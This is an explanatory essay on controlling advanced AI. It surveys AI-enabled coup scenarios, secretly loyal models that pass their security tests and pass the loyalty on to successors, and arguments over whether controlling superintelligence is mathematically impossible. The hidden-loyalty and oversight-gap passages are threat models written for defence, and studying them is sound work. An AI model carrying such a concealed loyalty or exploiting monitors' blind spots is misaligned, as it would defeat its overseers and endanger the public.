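People disagree about whether AI companies plan a handover of control to AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has denied wanting one. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replies that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests otherwise and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He considers the alternatives he has seen worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence. If he is right about that instability, executives could sincerely reject a handover and still bring one about by gradually delegating decisions to AI for convenience.

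### When the orders come from the wrong people

Control is relative, as Chin and colleagues observe, and one group can have it while another has lost it. An obedient superintelligence could give a few people more control than any ruler has ever had.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The danger begins when AI outdoes leading experts in fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, even if it is not better than people at everything.

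AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) starts with how coups work without AI, which helps explain what AI would change. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. In August 1991, hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take over the Soviet government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

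Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.6%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to about 77%. In practice, soldiers and officials watch each other and tend to join the side that seems to be winning, so their decisions aren't independent. But someone still has to be the first to refuse, and a plot that relies on AI systems involves fewer people who might.

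The most direct route is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one leader. This could happen openly, since a government might have ordinary military reasons to buy autonomous weapons and would want them to obey the chain of command. But perfectly obedient weapons would also carry out a leader's illegal orders, which individual human soldiers could refuse.

A plotter could also give a system a secret loyalty. The system would appear to serve a company or an army, and would pass its security tests, but it would really serve whoever built the loyalty in. The loyalty would be as hard to find as any other hidden aim. Investigators would have one advantage, because a person had to put the loyalty there and might have left records or talked to colleagues. That advantage shrinks as AI systems take over building other AI systems. One disloyal model could pass its loyalty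 on to its successors without another person ever seeing the instruction.

Forethought's remaining concern is exclusive access. If only a few people could use the most capable system, they would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff for planning, hacking and weapons design, and nobody else would have anything comparable to resist them with. The group might not need to break any law until very late.

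### How better control could make a coup easier

Much of what developers do to prevent a system from going rogue could help someone inside the company misuse it. A developer might train a system to refuse to take part in a coup. But a corrigible system accepts retraining, so whoever has the authority to retrain it can remove the refusal. Better methods for changing a system's goals would make this easier for the company's leaders.

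Secrecy has a similar effect. Strict security around a model's weights keeps out thieves, but it also means fewer people know what the model is doing. A developer that keeps its strongest model internal for safety reasons protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but also gives its own leaders abilities that no court, parliament or rival company has.

Some control measures guard against both a rogue system and an executive attempting a coup. A developer could keep records that no single person can alter, let outside auditors look for secret loyalties in its systems, publish the rules those systems follow, and require several people to approve any retraining that changes the rules. The approvers would have to be independent, because requiring several approvals makes little difference if the chief executive can dismiss all the approvers.

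A harder choice is how far the system should be able to refuse orders. If it never refuses, it gives the public no protection from the people who command it. But if it refuses some of its developer's orders, it is to that extent outside the developer's control, and it might misjudge which orders to refuse. For example, it could mistake a lawful emergency measure for a coup and leave a legitimate government unable to act.

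A compromise is to let the system refuse to take part but never let it resist shutdown or retraining. The unit that refused to storm the parliament in Moscow did something similar. It protected the building by staying away and did not attack the plotters. An AI system that behaved this way would remain corrigible, but anyone who wanted to use it for a coup would first have to retrain it. That gives other people a chance to notice, provided the developer has ensured that no one can retrain it alone or in secret.

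Someone who tried to seize power with AI would also increase the danger of a rogue system. The plotter would have to give the system weapons, computer access and freedom to plan, and could not easily ask people to check its work, because they might expose the plot. If the system turned out to have aims of its own, the plotter would already have removed the soldiers and officials who could have stopped it.

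## Has control been proved impossible?

Each method of control described so far might succeed or fail. Some writers claim that mathematics or logic rules out controlling a superintelligence at all. If they were right, people could keep control only by not building one. The best-known of these arguments relies on a result about ordinary computer programs that Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem

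The halting problem is to determine whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. A program that adds two numbers finishes, while one that counts upward until it reaches the largest whole number never does. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this correctly for every program.

Suppose somebody had a procedure that always predicted correctly whether a program would finish or run forever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would loop forever if the procedure predicted that it would finish, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so a procedure that is always right cannot exist.

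### A program that does harm only if it finishes

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used Turing's result to argue that perfect containment is impossible. Imagine a perfect harm detector, which can examine any program and its input and tell whether running it would harm people. The proof that no such detector exists has four steps:

1. Take any program, and write a new one that runs it in isolation and then, if it finishes, does something harmful.
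2. The new program does harm exactly when the original program finishes.
3. By examining the new program, the detector would therefore reveal whether the original one finishes.
4. This works for any program, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture has no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved it.

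Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable only if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act. This would require perfectly detecting when it would do harm. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the system being intelligent. A laptop with enough memory can also run any program, so nobody can build a perfect harm detector for laptops either. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people have no proof that opening a phone app won't launch nuclear missiles, yet they use their phones every day. They doubt that a superintelligence would be as safe in practice. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the theorem, which sets the same limit however much more capable the system is than people.

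### What a cautious checker can do

Rice's theorem extends Turing's limit to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) concludes that people must either restrict which programs they allow or accept that no method can judge every program.

Restricting programs is often practical. A developer could use a checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program safe. The checker would refuse some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, already works this way.

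Pérez-Acle proved that any such checker must miss a safe program about as long as the checker itself. The missed program performs the forbidden action if the checker approves it and otherwise does nothing. A reliable checker never approves it, so the program is safe, but it never does anything and few people would want to run it. Pérez-Acle also examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple programming language. Cautious methods proved 98.2% of them safe or unsafe and were never wrong.

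Testing is a poor substitute for proof. In another simulation, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while a 128-step test caught them all. But nobody had written these programs to fool the test. An adversary could write one that does nothing unsafe until step 129. If the checker required proof of safety instead, an adversary could only make it reject more programs.

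The developer could instead apply the rule for a limited time. If a program must avoid an action for an hour, the developer can find out whether it does by running it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program in every case.

Some rules are harder to check than others. If a program performs a forbidden action, anyone watching will eventually see it. But if a program must answer every request eventually, an unanswered request doesn't show that it has broken the rule, because the answer may still come. Pérez-Acle therefore recommends rules that a program satisfies by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

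### Proving one system safe

The halting problem doesn't prevent people from proving that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain that the usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step, and rules out the harm.

Suppose a controller fills a water tank 10 metres high. It adds water only when the level is below 9 metres, and never more than half a metre at a time. If the level starts below 9 metres, it can never pass 9.5 metres, so the tank cannot overflow. This argument holds for every possible sequence of requests for water, including requests from a superintelligence. Engineers have used proofs of this kind to verify an operating-system kernel and a compiler.

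Kang and Kim identify four places where risk remains after such a proof:

- **The proof checker.** It might accept an invalid proof. In 2026, AI helped to find several flaws of this kind in Lean, a widely used checker, and its developers fixed them.
- **The mathematical theory.** If its axioms contradicted each other, people could use it to prove false statements.
- **The specification.** It might not mean what people intended. A tank that never overflows could still hold poisoned water.
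- **The match with the real system.** The proof would be no help if the real tank had a second inlet that the engineers had left out.

A wider capability gap mainly increases the danger from flaws in the specification and mismatches with the real system, because a superintelligence would be better at finding what people had left out.

Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification, arguing that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas people would want a superintelligence to tackle epidemics, poverty and climate change. This objection is serious, but it concerns how useful a verified system would be, which their theorem doesn't settle. Developers might also verify only the gate through which a system acts, rather than the whole system. They would still need to specify precisely which actions the gate should block, and nobody has a precise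 definition of harm to an economy.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, so people could in principle check its output for every possible input. But with only 100 bits of input, checking a billion cases a second would take about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues instead suggest adding a "judge" program that examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

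The filter guarantees that every output satisfies the judge. Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written a judge that captures what people want, and they admit that writing one is the main practical difficulty. The guarantee can also fail when a developer runs the network in a loop, as in an AI agent, because the process may never finish. Melo and colleagues would therefore force every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps.

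Other constructive results also depend on strong assumptions. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* sketches a theorem that people would never create a dangerously capable system, but it assumes that AI abilities don't jump and that people stop when the alarm goes off.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues' approach covers only one fixed system at a time. A system that can rewrite itself may be safe now but unsafe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether it will stay safe when it changes, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate automatically. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) adds that no general procedure can always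 find an improvement when one exists.

These theorems again cover every possible case. A developer could require a proof that each change a system makes to itself preserves safety. The system would then improve more slowly, because nobody could find proofs for some safe changes. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. That is fair, but a slower system is still possible, and whether a developer would accept the delay depends on competition.

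Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having another AI system do the checking doesn't help, because any supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general, and would need its own supervisor. This argument is doubtful when the supervised system has to supply proofs, because a simple program can check them.

Even so, an overseer that never makes a mistake must leave some questions unanswered. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers a system that may answer "don't know" but never gives a false answer. Suppose a program runs this system on the program's own code, loops forever if the system answers that the program always stops, and otherwise stops. That answer would be false, so the system can't give it, and the program therefore stops. People who trust the system can work out that the program stops, but the system can't give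 that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. Their definition of "human-level" requires the system to solve every problem that a person can provably solve, so failing one specially constructed puzzle disqualifies it. That failure does little to show that the system would make a bad overseer, because saying "don't know" is usually safe and a different system could solve the puzzle.

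### Yampolskiy's broader argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collects impossibility results from many fields, not only the halting problem, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe.

He argues more broadly that controlling a system requires people to explain its decisions, predict its actions and verify that it will behave, and that each of these has limits. An explanation simple enough to follow leaves something out. To predict everything a superintelligence would do, people would have to be as intelligent as it is. Verification can increase confidence but cannot provide certainty, particularly if the system rewrites itself.

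Control requires people to predict whether a system's results will stay within acceptable limits, which may be much easier than predicting each action. In chess, a novice playing a grandmaster can predict that they will lose without predicting any of the grandmaster's moves. Similarly, a developer with a trustworthy superintelligence could expect it to find a cure for a disease without knowing how. A chess arbiter much weaker than either player can also reject an illegal move without understanding the plan behind a legal one.

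But running an economy has no equivalent of the rules of chess, which define winning and list every legal move. The comparison is also discouraging if the system's aims conflict with its developer's, because the developer is then in the novice's position and can predict that the system will win.

Yampolskiy also offers a paradox in which someone gives a perfectly obedient system the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. This shows that no system can follow every order that people could put into words, but not that people would lose control, since the system could stop and ask what they meant.

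He then imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes orders literally stops in the middle of the motorway. One with some common sense pulls over, and one that tries to work out what the passenger wants drives to the nearest toilet. A car that makes all the decisions might take the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy argues that people can trade control for safety along this range but can't have both with 100% certainty. He accepts that a compromise could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

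Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anything short of 100% is good enough. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports an argument that Yampolskiy made in a podcast interview, where he compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He said permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, and a fatal mistake would leave no second chance.

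Not every bug would be fatal, however, and the risk need not stay constant. If the chance of catastrophe began at 1% a year and halved each year, the total risk would stay below 2% forever. The risk would fall like this only if safeguards improved faster than the systems they had to restrain, and no impossibility theorem settles whether they would. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), concludes that results like the undecidability of the halting problem rule out 100% guarantees of security, and that some other theorems are too specific or depend on unstated assumptions.

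### Must the less intelligent side lose?

*On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) claims that control is impossible by definition, because a superintelligence is more intelligent than any human and only something at least as intelligent could limit what it does. Rudnick admits that this isn't true of intelligence in general, since a parasitic fungus can take over an ant's muscles, so he applies the rule only to superintelligences. But the rule then assumes what the argument is supposed to prove, that a less intelligent being can't limit a superintelligence.

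The law of requisite variety is a more serious reason for the same suspicion. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated it in the 1950s, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) quotes his summary that "variety can destroy variety." Variety here means the number of different states something can be in, or the logarithm of that number.

Suppose a dial has six positions, numbered 0 to 5. Something knocks it to any one of them, and a regulator has to bring it back to 0 by turning it clockwise.

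| Turns the regulator can make | Positions where the dial may end up |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 steps | 0 |
| 0, 2 or 4 steps | 0 or 1 |
| 0 or 3 steps | 0, 1 or 2 |

With six possible disturbances and only two responses, the regulator can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than three, however cleverly it chooses.

Some writers conclude that people must lose control of advanced AI. *The CASE Framework* (2026) argues that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially" because the variety of AI agents' behaviour grows rapidly with their number, tools and autonomy, while the variety of human responses is fixed.

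This inference overlooks that a regulator needs variety only against disturbances that would defeat its goal, which is also how Chin and colleagues describe the requirement. If the regulator only has to keep the dial between 0 and 2, two responses are enough. Similarly, a locked door is a single response to every plan that needs the key. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) accordingly presents the law as a condition for *complete* control.

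People can also change how much variety each side has. The CASE Framework recommends the management theorist Stafford Beer's remedy of increasing the overseers' variety, for instance with AI assistants, and reducing the agents' variety.

The law still identifies real weaknesses. A regulator can't respond to differences it can't detect. If a reviewer can only rate a system's work from 1 to 5, each rating carries at most 2.32 bits of information, and someone who sees only the rating can distinguish at most five cases. Ashby also pointed out that a regulator that learns about disturbances only through its own errors can never be perfect, because without errors it would get no information. A thermostat can safely let a room cool slightly before it responds, but people can't wait for a catastrophe and would need to detect the danger before it did any damage. A hostile superintelligence would also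 look for disturbances its overseers had missed.

### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy argues that researchers should show that control is possible before they invest in achieving it. He writes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before spending resources on it, and that nobody has published a proof that people can control a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, replies that declaring a problem unsolvable is an enormously strong claim, because it covers every method that anyone will ever think of and a single success would refute it. He also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from a failure to see a solution. Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, says that early failures are weak evidence that alignment is impossible. He adds that even a proof of impossibility would be useful, because it would help people agree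 not to build dangerous systems.

Anyone who says that control is possible or impossible should have to show it. A developer about to train a superintelligence has a greater responsibility than someone debating the question, because other people will bear the consequences if the developer is wrong. Like engineers who want to open a bridge, the developer should have to show that its own design is safe. It doesn't have to prove that every conceivable superintelligence could be controlled, but it can't justify going ahead just because nobody has proved control impossible.
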